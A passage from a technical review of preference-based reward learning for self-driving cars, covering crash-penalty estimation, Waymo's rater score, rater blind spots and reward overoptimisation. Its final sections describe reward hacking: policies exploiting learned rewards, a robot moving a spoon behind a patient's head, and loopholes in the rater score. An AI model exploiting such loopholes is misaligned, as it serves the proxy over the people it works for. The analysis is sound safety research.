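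The second assumption is that each clip's outcome is certain, so raters never judge a risk. The third is that no comparisons connect a crash to larger amounts of progress. Dropping either assumption could help.

### When everyone agrees

In practice, all the raters may prefer the crash-free drive. The model then has no best estimate of the gap in reward between the two drives, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Something else has to limit the gap, perhaps the end of training or a regulariser such as the penalty on large rewards that Nayak and colleagues used.

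The regulariser then determines the size of the gap. A simple one adds β times the square of the gap to the loss. With unanimous raters, the gap that minimises the loss is about 4.7 when β = 0.001 and about 10.7 when β is a thousand times smaller. By choosing a setting meant to keep training stable, the developer has also chosen how bad a crash is, probably without knowing it.

Comparisons also don't set a threshold for "safe enough". Nayak and colleagues showed people pairs of clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, which makes the choice easier. But the loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every clip in one scene leaves the loss unchanged. Raters might prefer the slower of two speeds both on a clear road, where either speed is fine, and in thick fog, where neither is acceptable. Their answers wouldn't show this difference between the scenes.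 Including a clip in which the car stays parked would provide a reference point.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a related gap. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the predicted choices unchanged too. But in a task that can end early, the constant can change the best behaviour. At ten steps a second, a constant of −0.01 lowers a car's total reward by 0.1 per second. After 70 seconds in a traffic jam, the car has lost 7, the same as the crash penalty in the example above, but a crash would also have ended the drive and stopped the losses. With a positive constant, the car might avoid its destination to keep the drive going. In the paper's grid-world experiments, rewards learned in the usual way performed catastrophically badly until Knox and colleagues added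 a correction for this.

### Gambles, chains and safety labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people about gambles. Knox and colleagues prove that this may be necessary, using an agent that can play safe and get 0 or take a risk with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing gives −10. If winning gives 11, the risk averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If winning gives 9, the risk averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A rater who compares only outcomes, and never makes a mistake, ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so these comparisons can't show whether the agent should take the risk.

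A rater could instead choose between a cancelled 10-km trip and one with a stated chance of a crash. If the chance starts at one in two and halves with each question, it reaches about one in a million by the 20th question. A rater who finds the two options equally good at one crash per 100,000 trips has set the penalty at about a million times the reward for a kilometre. These choices give far more information about the penalty than a thousand pairs in which one car crashes and the other doesn't. However, people judge small probabilities inconsistently, and a video clip can't show a chance of one in 100,000.

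Chaining comparisons avoids the need for small probabilities. Raters might judge one crash as bad as ten near misses, one near miss as bad as ten episodes of hard braking, and so on down to a kilometre of lost progress. Six such comparisons, each with a factor of ten, would make a crash a million times as bad as losing that kilometre. Errors also multiply, so if every factor is twice what it should be, the final ratio is 64 times too high. The method also assumes that ten near misses are ten times as bad as one, which raters may not believe.

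Supporters of constraints would rather avoid the price altogether by having people label drives safe or unsafe, which provides the threshold that comparisons lack.

Combining safety labels with comparisons can weaken the labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example for Safe RLHF, the language-model method with a separate cost model, which is supposed to give safe answers a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost. Suppose people label two answers safe but consistently judge one slightly more harmful. With about five answers per prompt, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and the slightly worse answer gets a cost of about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

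That error makes a policy too cautious, but comparisons can also make the learned cost too low. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce costs spread evenly around their average, while true costs usually include a few extreme values. The learned cost therefore understates the average harm, and a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost may exceed it in actual driving. This error is more worrying for crashes because the rare extreme values are what matter.

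### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

All of this assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this, and give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

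They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible from the same starting point. If each action has a predictable result, then

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the return that the best possible driving would earn from that state onwards. Suppose a crash costs 10 and a scrape 1. The first car starts safely, with V = 0, earns nothing and ends with a crash unavoidable, so V = −10 and its regret is 10. The second starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, so V = −1. It gets the scrape and ends safely, and its regret is 0.

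To test this, they taught people a delivery game on a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare short clips. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when data were scarce, though both models produced such policies when data were plentiful.

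The study provides little evidence of how bad people think a crash is. The instructions had already set the price of hitting a sheep at $50, and the researchers removed participants who preferred hitting one to not hitting one, taking this as a sign of confusion or inattention. Still, the distinction between regret and total reward affects how to interpret comparisons of crashes. A crash that no driver could have avoided has a regret of zero. If raters judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by total reward, it may learn that such crashes carry no penalty. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of misreading.

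A preference model based on regret can in principle solve the gamble problem. A rater who knows that winning earns a reward of 11 will approve of taking the risk even in a clip where the agent loses, which shows that the risk was worthwhile. But this works only because the rater already knows which risks are worth taking, and for driving that information is missing. A model based on total reward is also simpler to fit, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. Developers can partly avoid choosing between the two models by showing raters whole drives from the same starting point, since the models then agree if actions have predictable results.

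### Checking a reward against preferences

Comparisons may be more useful for testing a reward than for producing one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward's ranking of drives matches a person's:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Without ties, a reward that matches the person's ranking on 130 of 148 pairs scores 0.76.

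Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 experienced practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the return of each clip in 15 expert-ranked pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were so small, but the coefficient takes little computation and needs no training run. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use it to discard unpromising rewards written by a language model before devoting computing time to them.

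The coefficient measures only whether a reward ranks outcomes in the right order, so a reward with a crash penalty of 7 km and one with a penalty of a million can both score 1 if every comparison is between outcomes that are certain. Muslimani and colleagues found that even the same preferences can produce different penalties. They turned the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC, and compared it with the standard Bradley–Terry loss in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They trained both on the same preferences for timid driving and fixed every weight except those for overtaking and collisions. The standard loss gave a collision penalty of 0.8, and Soft-TAC gave 2.4. In another experiment, on preferences for faster laps, the weights on progress were 0.5 and 7.0, respectively.

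They attribute the difference in the progress weight to how the losses handle pairs that the reward ranks wrongly. The standard loss keeps pulling the weight back to correct these pairs, while Soft-TAC largely stops correcting them. Soft-TAC produced faster laps and more distinct driving styles, so it may well be the better loss. But a collision counted three times as heavily, even though no rater had expressed a stronger dislike of collisions.

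The coefficient could test the size of the crash penalty if the pairs included gambles. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, defines it for rankings of probability distributions over trajectories as well as single trajectories. For example, a person could be asked to choose between staying parked and a 10-km trip with a one in 1,000 chance of a crash. The trip scores higher than staying parked if the penalty is 7, but lower if it is a million. The person's answer would therefore distinguish between the two rewards, which comparisons of ordinary clips could not do, however many were collected.

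### What would settle it

Offering people a minute saved in exchange for smaller and smaller crash risks could test whether they give avoiding a crash absolute priority. If they refuse at one in a million, at one in a trillion, and at every smaller risk, then continuity fails and no reward can represent their preferences. If they start accepting at some risk, that risk shows how bad they consider a crash relative to losing a minute.

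For comparisons, researchers could ask one group of people to judge the severity of the same crash by ranking clips, by choosing between gambles and through a chain of smaller incidents. If the clip rankings imply a penalty of 7 km and the other two methods both imply one near a million km, ordinary preference data can't supply the penalty, however much developers collect. If all three roughly agree, the worry is mostly theoretical. The researchers would then need to train a policy with each penalty and test it where parked vehicles or fog hide the danger, because a skilled policy that can see everything avoids crashes under almost any penalty. None of the preference-trained driving systems in the previous section has been tested this way.

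## Do human raters supply the safety information that is needed?

No method of fitting a reward to human judgements can recover a danger that the raters missed or never saw. Raters also have little to notice in most driving, because almost any sensible path through an ordinary scene is safe. To address this, Waymo collected scenes in which the choice of path matters. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of 4,021 driving segments. Each lasts 20 seconds and shows a kind of situation that makes up less than 0.03 per cent of driving, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road.

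Waymo used handwritten rules and a multimodal language model to search its driving logs for such scenes. In a test on 6.4 million miles of logs, the search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then discarded about 70 per cent of those. Trained raters scored possible paths through the scenes. Waymo has published the scores for 479 segments, and the VL-DPO experiments in an earlier section used scores of this kind.

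### From a video to a score out of ten

A rater first watches the whole segment, decides what the car should have done, and picks the critical moment. The critical moment is the earliest frame in which the danger is visible and the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. The rater also writes down why they chose that frame.

A prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The rater chooses three of these, including at least one that represents good driving. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or for inefficiency, such as hesitating. The rater may deduct more if a path has several faults.

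A planner under test will seldom produce exactly one of the three rated paths. Xu and colleagues therefore defined the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which depends on how close the planner's path comes to the rated ones after three seconds and after five. For each rated path,

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Here s is the rater's score, Δ_long and Δ_lat are the distances between the two paths along and across the direction of travel, and τ_long and τ_lat are the tolerances in those directions. If the rated path starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after three seconds, and 7.2 metres along and 1.8 metres across after five seconds. At walking pace they are half as large. The planner gets the best of its three scores at each of the two times, and the RFS is the average of those two scores. Anything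 below 4 counts as 4.

Suppose the best path brakes from 12 m/s for a pedestrian and has a score of 10. The planner brakes later, so its path is 3 metres further along after three seconds and 9 metres further along after five. The 3-metre gap is within the tolerance, so the score at three seconds is the full 10. At five seconds, m = 9 / 7.2 = 1.25, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. If neither of the other rated paths gives a better result, the RFS is 7.8.

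If the planner's path had been 7 metres further along after five seconds instead of 9, it would have scored 10, as would a path that stopped 7 metres short. The formula gives these two paths the same score even though they are very different if the pedestrian is on a crossing. *DriveDPO* criticised imitation losses for the same flaw.

### The score as a safety specification

Xu and colleagues designed the RFS to evaluate planners in a public competition. But developers who want human judgements for training may well use it too, and at least one team has, so it matters what behaviour the RFS would specify as a training signal.

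A path loses 2 of its 10 points for a near miss. It also loses 2 for needless braking and hesitation combined, so a path with a near miss can score 8, the same as a path with both of the other faults. A path with one safety fault and one legal fault would score 6, which Xu and colleagues describe as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. If each of the five criteria counts once, a path that fails them all still scores 2. Raters presumably give a lower score to a path that runs someone over, but then their discretion determines most of the difference in score between a fatal collision and a clumsy manoeuvre. The paper does not report how often two raters agree.

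The floor of 4 removes much of this discretion again. A planner that reproduces a path to which raters gave 0 gets 4, and so does one that turns right where all three rated paths turn left. A floor is reasonable for evaluation, since a path far from all three may be a good one that nobody rated. As a specification, it is as lenient as PDMS in the earlier example of a hidden pedestrian. If a cautious path that brakes needlessly scores 9, and a faster path scores 10 when it misses the pedestrian and 4 when it hits them, the faster path has the higher average score as long as the chance of a collision is below one in six. If there were no floor and a collision scored 0, the limit would be one in ten. A scale from 0 to 10 that deducts a whole point for needless braking cannot express how bad a crash is, because it can count a crash as at most ten times as bad as needless braking.

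### Does a high rating mean a safe path?

Xu and colleagues compared the RFS of 19 competition entries with a simpler measure, the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took. The two were only mildly correlated. One entry, WayNet, was among the best on distance but had a lower RFS than most, and the reverse was true of HMVLM. Xu and colleagues conclude that distance alone can't measure good driving in hard scenes. That seems right, but a weak correlation doesn't show which measure better reflects safety.

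*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. For 151 scenes from the Waymo dataset, annotators saw a planner's path next to the recorded expert's and judged whether the planner's path added any threat. They judged that 40 per cent of paths in the highest of ten RFS bands did. Distance from the expert's path predicted these threats better than the RFS did.

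Both results need to be read with some caution. A path identical to the expert's has a distance of zero and by definition adds no threat, which gives distance an advantage. "Threat" also covers 32 faults that the team derived from California's driver handbook, some of which are merely poor driving. One planner, Poutine, added a threat in 65 per cent of scenes, but a collision threat in only 17 per cent. The 40 per cent figure suggests that a path with a high RFS can still have faults that a person notices when asked about them, not that two in five highly rated paths were about to hit something. One reason RFS can miss these faults is that the three rated paths don't always include one similar to the expert's.

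Sun, Zheng and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of scenes for Poutine with the worst tenth for a second planner, RAP. The two sets overlapped by 25 per cent when scenes were ranked by RFS and by 56 per cent when ranked by distance. The researchers take the 25 per cent overlap as a sign of noisy ratings and sparse coverage, although the two planners may also have different weaknesses. The scenes flagged by the researchers' own threat labels overlapped by 73 per cent, but those labels covered at least half of the scenes for each planner, and sets that large overlap heavily by chance.

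### Where people and rule-based scores disagree

Human judgement may add information because it doesn't always seem to match the written scores. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that EPDMS, the extended benchmark score, gives the human drivers in its own recordings an average of only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1. The drivers lose points mainly for progress and lane keeping, often for doing something sensible, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle.

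The team built 5,730 pairs from such scenes, each with the human driver's path and an alternative. In 3,289 pairs, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 2,441, the paths differ only in progress, and the human's is slower. Both paths score perfectly on every other component of EPDMS, so no pair contains a collision that the score could detect.

The main author discarded the test pairs that were too ambiguous and labelled the remaining 1,166 alone. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed with those labels. Most of the 4,564 training pairs had no human label. For the pairs that trade lane keeping against progress, the team assumed that the human's path was better. For the others, it used GPT-5's choices, after finding that GPT-5 agreed with the author 82 per cent of the time.

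Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model, also called DriveCritic, on the training pairs. It picked the author's choice in 76.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without the labelling instructions and 41.4 per cent for EPDMS. EPDMS did worse than chance because the team had looked for scenes in which they expected it to fail, so its figure doesn't estimate how often people disagree with it in general.

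Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to combine human judgement with rules in *DriveJudge*. Their vision-language model selects the rules that apply to a scene, for example leaving out lane keeping when the car has to go round roadworks. Ordinary code then computes the score from the remaining rules. They tested it on 862 of the 1,166 DriveCritic pairs. The first row of the table gives the score of a judge that always chooses the human driver's path. The first figure in that row follows from the label counts that Song and colleagues report.

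| Agreement with the labels (%) | All 1,166 pairs | 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver's path | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| EPDMS | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| DriveCritic | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| DriveJudge | not tested | 82.8 |

Sun, Xie and colleagues say that they removed the other 304 pairs by hand because neither path was clearly better. The original labels also contain exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the author preferred the slower, human path. The table is consistent with these being the removed pairs. Removing them would leave the human's path as the right answer in 608 of 862 cases, or 70.5 per cent. It would also raise EPDMS's accuracy to about 56 per cent, because EPDMS always favours the faster path in such pairs and so got all 304 wrong.

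The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the cleaned test contains no case in which a person preferred the slower of two otherwise flawless paths. The filter would then have removed as noise any case where a person slowed down for something the rules don't score, which is the kind of information human judgement was supposed to add.

The two teams also describe the labels differently. Sun, Xie and colleagues write that GPT-4 annotated the pairs and people verified them, whereas Song and colleagues write that the author annotated the test set. This matters because someone checking a language model's answer may let a doubtful one pass.

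People labelled DriveJudge's own dataset, which consists of 33,577 two-second windows from segments in which human drivers had scored badly under the rules. The annotators said whether the driving was reasonable and briefly explained why. They accepted about 85 per cent of the windows, including one in which the car crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped lorry. They rejected others in which the car ran a red light or crept too close to pedestrians. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable window, DriveJudge scores the reasonable one higher 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for EPDMS. So people can say when a rule shouldn't apply, and a model can partly learn this from them. It is harder to tell from a two-second window whether they are too forgiving of driving that happened to end well.

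### What raters can't see

Raters can only judge what the display shows. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2026), 21 people watched simplified overhead videos of two paths through each of seven scenes. Nobody chose the path that hit a car, and only one person chose the path that hit a pedestrian. But 7 of the 20 people who answered the cyclist question chose the path that hit the cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to make out.

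A reward fitted to these votes would repeat the mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote of 13 to 7 gives a reward gap of ln(13/7), or about 0.6. In another scene, 19 of the 21 preferred the shorter of two safe routes, which gives a gap of about 2.3. Hitting a cyclist would then count for much less than taking a route 14 per cent longer.

Overall, 84.9 per cent of the votes matched a simple rule that puts safety first, then closeness to the destination, then a short route. This does not show that people put safety first, because safety and closeness to the destination did not conflict in any of the seven scenes, and a rule that put the destination first matched just as many votes.

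Waymo's raters had a much better display, with camera images, a map and every road user marked. They could also move forward in time to compare each path with what the other road users did next. But those road users were partly responding to how the car actually drove. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the car didn't slow down. A path that slows to let the pedestrian cross will look needlessly cautious, since the pedestrian never moves in the recording. A path that pulls out in front of another car might look like a crash, although the other driver would have braked. Simulated traffic can react, but Sun, Zheng and colleagues warn that it tends to give way to everyone, so a planner that accelerates when it should yield may never hit anything. In either case, judging a near miss that depends on someone else's reaction is largely guesswork.

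Seeing what happened next also encourages raters to judge a path by its outcome instead of its risk. If no child ran out from behind the parked van, raters may deduct a point for needless braking from a path that slowed down in case one did. The previous section described the same problem of judging gambles by their results. Showing raters only what the car could have known at the time might help, although they would then have to estimate small probabilities.

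Some judgements depend on what raters believe about the car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two clips, one in which a car waits behind a slow driver and one in which it overtakes legally and returns safely to its lane. Whether overtaking is the better choice depends on how reliably the car can do it, which one successful attempt doesn't show. Two raters who agree about how much risk is acceptable will therefore choose different clips if only one of them trusts the car to overtake safely.

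Expertise helps with some of this. In the threat study, the three annotators who were researchers on the project gave the same answer in 79 per cent of cases. The other two were less consistent, and had trouble working out how the car would move from a path drawn on a camera image. But even careful annotators disagree about some hazards. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) had three people list the acceptable responses to rare obstacles, and they agreed less about hazards on the road than about other cases. The paper attributes this to real ambiguity, for instance about whether to stay in lane cautiously or steer round the obstacle.

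The rating criteria also limit whose interests count. Waymo's criteria cover collisions, near misses and traffic law, which protect everyone, but the rest describe how well the car drives. A path that passes a cyclist legally and without a near miss can score 10 even if the cyclist finds it frightening. No criterion is specific to cyclists, nearby residents or the driver behind. Developers could fill part of this gap by having raters play the pedestrian or cyclist in a simulator and rate the car from that position.

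Finally, the worst events are even rarer than the rarest scenes. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, the 6.4 million miles in its search test would include only one or two crashes with a serious injury. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of difficult moments but very few that would show a rater how fatal crashes happen.

### Choosing scenes and asking for reasons

Supporters of human feedback can reply that these are faults of particular studies. Raters shown random clips of ordinary driving would tell a developer almost nothing about danger, and Waymo already does much better by searching for hard scenes. Developers can also ask raters for the reasons behind their judgements, since they can't tell from a total score of 8 whether a path lost points for nearly hitting someone or for hesitating. Waymo's raters consider these faults separately, so publishing each deduction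 would preserve the difference.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested the value of raters' reasons for their preferences in a simple racing game. A person first drove in a learned simulator and deliberately left the road at times, so that the clips would include unsafe driving. The rater then said whether each of two clips was safe, and compared them only if both were safe. The reward model was trained with a target probability of 1 for preferences based on safety and 0.75 for all others.

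With 500 questions, the resulting car drove onto the grass significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences. Giving the extra information took the rater only slightly longer, 7.9 seconds per question instead of 7.1. But the car was slower and covered less of the track, as a designer who puts safety first would expect.

A second rater labelled the same clips. The two raters disagreed on about 2 per cent of the questions they both answered when at least one clip was unsafe, and on 23 per cent when both clips were safe. This is encouraging because it suggests that people agree more about unsafe clips, where agreement matters most. But both had skipped 172 of the 600 questions, some of them because the case was ambiguous. The method also failed when more than 15 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, and 35 per cent of the people who saw the hard-to-see cyclist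 made the wrong choice.

The game shows the whole situation from above, and raters can easily see when the vehicle leaves the road. The experiment therefore supports asking raters for reasons when they can see the danger. In their reasons, raters can't describe a pedestrian whom neither they nor the camera saw, or a driver who would have failed to brake.

### Checking ratings against crashes

Studies so far mostly compare ratings with other ratings. To find out whether raters supply safety information, researchers would need to compare the ratings with later crashes or with a good estimate of crash risk.

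An easier test would use a simulator. Researchers could run each of the three rated paths thousands of times, varying how other road users react and sometimes placing a pedestrian behind a parked van. If the ratings reflect risk, the car should crash more often on paths that scored 6 than on paths that scored 9 in the same scene. It should also crash more often on a path that lost 2 points for safety than on one that lost 2 for braking and inefficiency. The results would be reliable only if the simulated people made mistakes at a realistic rate.

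A test on real roads would avoid that weakness but need a lot of driving. Raters could score recordings of ordinary driving by many drivers, without knowing who later crashed, and researchers could then compare the later crash records of the highest- and lowest-rated groups. At the average American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, a group that drives 100 million km would have about 120 crashes. If the better-rated group had a third fewer over the same distance, the difference would probably be too large to attribute to chance. Detecting a difference in deaths would take far more driving.

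Researchers should also score the same recordings with EPDMS and time to collision. If the ratings predict crashes that those measures miss, human judgement belongs in the safety specification. If they don't, developers can still use raters to teach a car when to cross a lane line or how to yield, but they will need another source for the crash penalty.

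## Do policies exploit learned rewards as they exploit written ones?

Even if raters judge every clip correctly, a reward model must also score driving they never saw. Training moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, which may include driving missing from the comparisons. Policies often exploit written rewards, as when a car in Tartu drove round a stop line to avoid a penalty. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their developers had not expected, and many of these solutions exploited a flaw in the objective. A learned reward might have fewer such flaws, since people can reject bad behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, provided they see it.

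### How an accurate model can produce a bad policy

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist. Under the starting policy, the car waits 60 per cent of the time, overtakes with a wide gap 39.99 per cent of the time, and squeezes past 0.01 per cent of the time. The true rewards are 0.8 for waiting, 1 for the wide overtake and −10 for squeezing past. A reward model has learned the first two exactly but gives squeezing past a reward of 2, because in its training data the car got ahead of cyclists only when it was driving well.

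On the starting policy's behaviour, the model's average error is only 0.0012. Raters comparing 1,000 pairs of clips from that policy would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing the car squeeze past even once. The table shows the results of training on this reward with the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy.

| Policy | Squeezes past (%) | Learned reward | True reward |
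|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| β = 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.1 | 82 | 1.81 | −8.03 |

With a strong penalty, training helps a little because the policy overtakes properly more often. As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward falls sharply.

Fluri and colleagues study this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure a policy's regret, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible. They prove that a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from the initial policy.

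The cyclist example shows why both halves of the result hold. If the average error is ε and every behaviour has a probability of at least p in the data, the error on any single behaviour is at most ε/p. Choosing the behaviour with the highest learned reward then gives a regret of at most 2ε/p. Here p is 0.0001, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.000005, which is 240 times smaller than the model's. A developer can't tell whether the average error is small enough without knowing how rare the worst behaviour is.

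### Robots with accurate reward models

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found such failures in three simulated robot tasks. They used a known true reward to label about 52,000 pairs of trajectories and trained a reward model on those pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

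| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Success, learned reward (%) | Success, true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

In nearly all the training trajectories for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth. On the test trajectories, the signed distance worked almost as well as the true distance. But the policy trained on this learned reward moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

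In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one (277 against 124 in the feeding task), so the fault was in the reward and not in the optimisation. Tien and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict the quality of the resulting policy, and a more accurate model sometimes led to a worse policy. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, helped a great deal, but in driving it is seldom obvious which inputs are irrelevant.

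### How far a policy can safely move

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the scores of one large reward model counted as the truth. That model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used them to train smaller reward models and then trained policies on those. The true score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed the formula

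R = d(a − b·log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is measured from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

Preference methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score.

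Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their tests, the best achievable gain grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) increases by only 40 per cent over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory also implies that the permitted KL should grow with log M, so each extra unit of KL needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A large reward model again supplied the labels, and the tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the numbers may not apply to a driving policy and human raters.

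Written criteria can produce the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions with rewards based on a written rubric. Its true score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then fell, while the score it was optimising rose to 72 per cent.

The decline isn't inevitable for either kind of reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount still ranks behaviours correctly. Errors do harm when they favour a particular kind of bad behaviour, such as driving too close to a cyclist.

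### Three driving systems trained in different ways

The leaderboard for Waymo's rater score seems to offer a direct test of this question in driving. Three of its systems use versions of the same vision-language model, and Xu and colleagues list how the systems differ.

| System | Rater score | Reward in the second stage | Driving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.99 | rater score | Waymo, CoVLA |
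| HMVLM | 7.74 | no reinforcement learning | Waymo |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | distance to the logged path | Waymo, nuPlan, nuScenes |

The ranking suggests that training on human ratings helps and that training on distance is worse than no reinforcement learning, but training on ratings accounts for only 0.08 of *Poutine*'s 0.25 lead over HMVLM. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) also submitted the system without its reinforcement learning stage, and it scored 7.91, which would still have won.

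Other choices mattered more. On the validation scenes, Poutine scored 8.12 before reinforcement learning. Without CoVLA, a set of Japanese driving videos, it scored 7.95, and without the automatically written captions it scored 7.94. The three systems differ in data and captions, so we can't isolate the effect of the reward from the leaderboard. Poutine also trained on the test's metric, using 479 other scenes, which gives it an advantage over a system that trained on distance.

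Another team later retrained AutoVLA on Waymo data alone, using the rater score as the reward. On 100 held-out scenes, its score rose only from 6.74 to 6.79. Changing the reward was evidently not enough to make AutoVLA competitive.

None of these scores shows whether Poutine exploited the ratings. To test this, the annotators in the previous section's threat study could also judge Poutine as it was before reinforcement learning. Comparing their judgments of the two versions would show whether training on ratings had made the driving safer or only brought it closer to paths that raters had scored.

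### Two loopholes in the rater score

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), who retrained AutoVLA, found two ways a policy could exploit the rater score. Paths are scored only at three and five seconds, so a path can swerve between those moments without lowering its score. Also, only the best match among the three rated paths counts, so a policy can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy and ignore the other two.

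Their system, DIAL, trains on a repaired version. It checks the path after every second from one to five, and it replaces the best match with a weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖ·sₖ·mₖ, where wₖ is proportional to e^(τ·sₖ)

Here sₖ is the rater's score for path k, mₖ is 1 when the planned path is within the tolerance of path k and shrinks towards 0 as it moves away, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best-rated path. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by moving closer to one path.

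Suppose raters gave three well-separated paths scores of 10, 8 and 4. Under the original score, copying the second path earns 8, four-fifths of the maximum. With τ = 0.3, the setting Lu and colleagues chose, copying the best path earns 5.8 and copying the second earns 2.6, less than half as much. But this repair creates a new incentive to compromise. If the first two paths are close together, a path within the tolerance of both earns 8.4, more than one that follows the best path but strays outside the tolerance of the second.

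DIAL also changes how the policy explores. A policy trained to copy one recorded path per scene tends to generate near-identical paths, which gives GRPO little to compare. DIAL therefore generates two paths for each of eight manoeuvres, including braking, turning and changing lanes. On the 100 held-out scenes, this change and the repaired reward together raised the score from 7.70 to 8.21.

The score was 7.99 with the original reward, 7.97 when only the check at extra points in time was added, and 8.15 when only the weighted sum was added. The extra points may still have helped, because the held-out score is the ordinary rater score, with both loopholes, and a policy that stopped swerving between the third and fifth seconds would not score higher for it. A proper test of that repair would measure the motion between the scored points. The team also used the held-out scores to choose τ and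 the best checkpoint, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

In a variant that generated paths for only the predicted manoeuvre, the training score kept rising, to 8.16, while the held-out score fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking. It could also be overfitting, since the policy trained on only 338 scenes and could have memorised their rated paths. A policy that exploits a loophole in the metric would score well on new scenes too, so the held-out score would not reveal the exploit.

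### A learned copy of a written score

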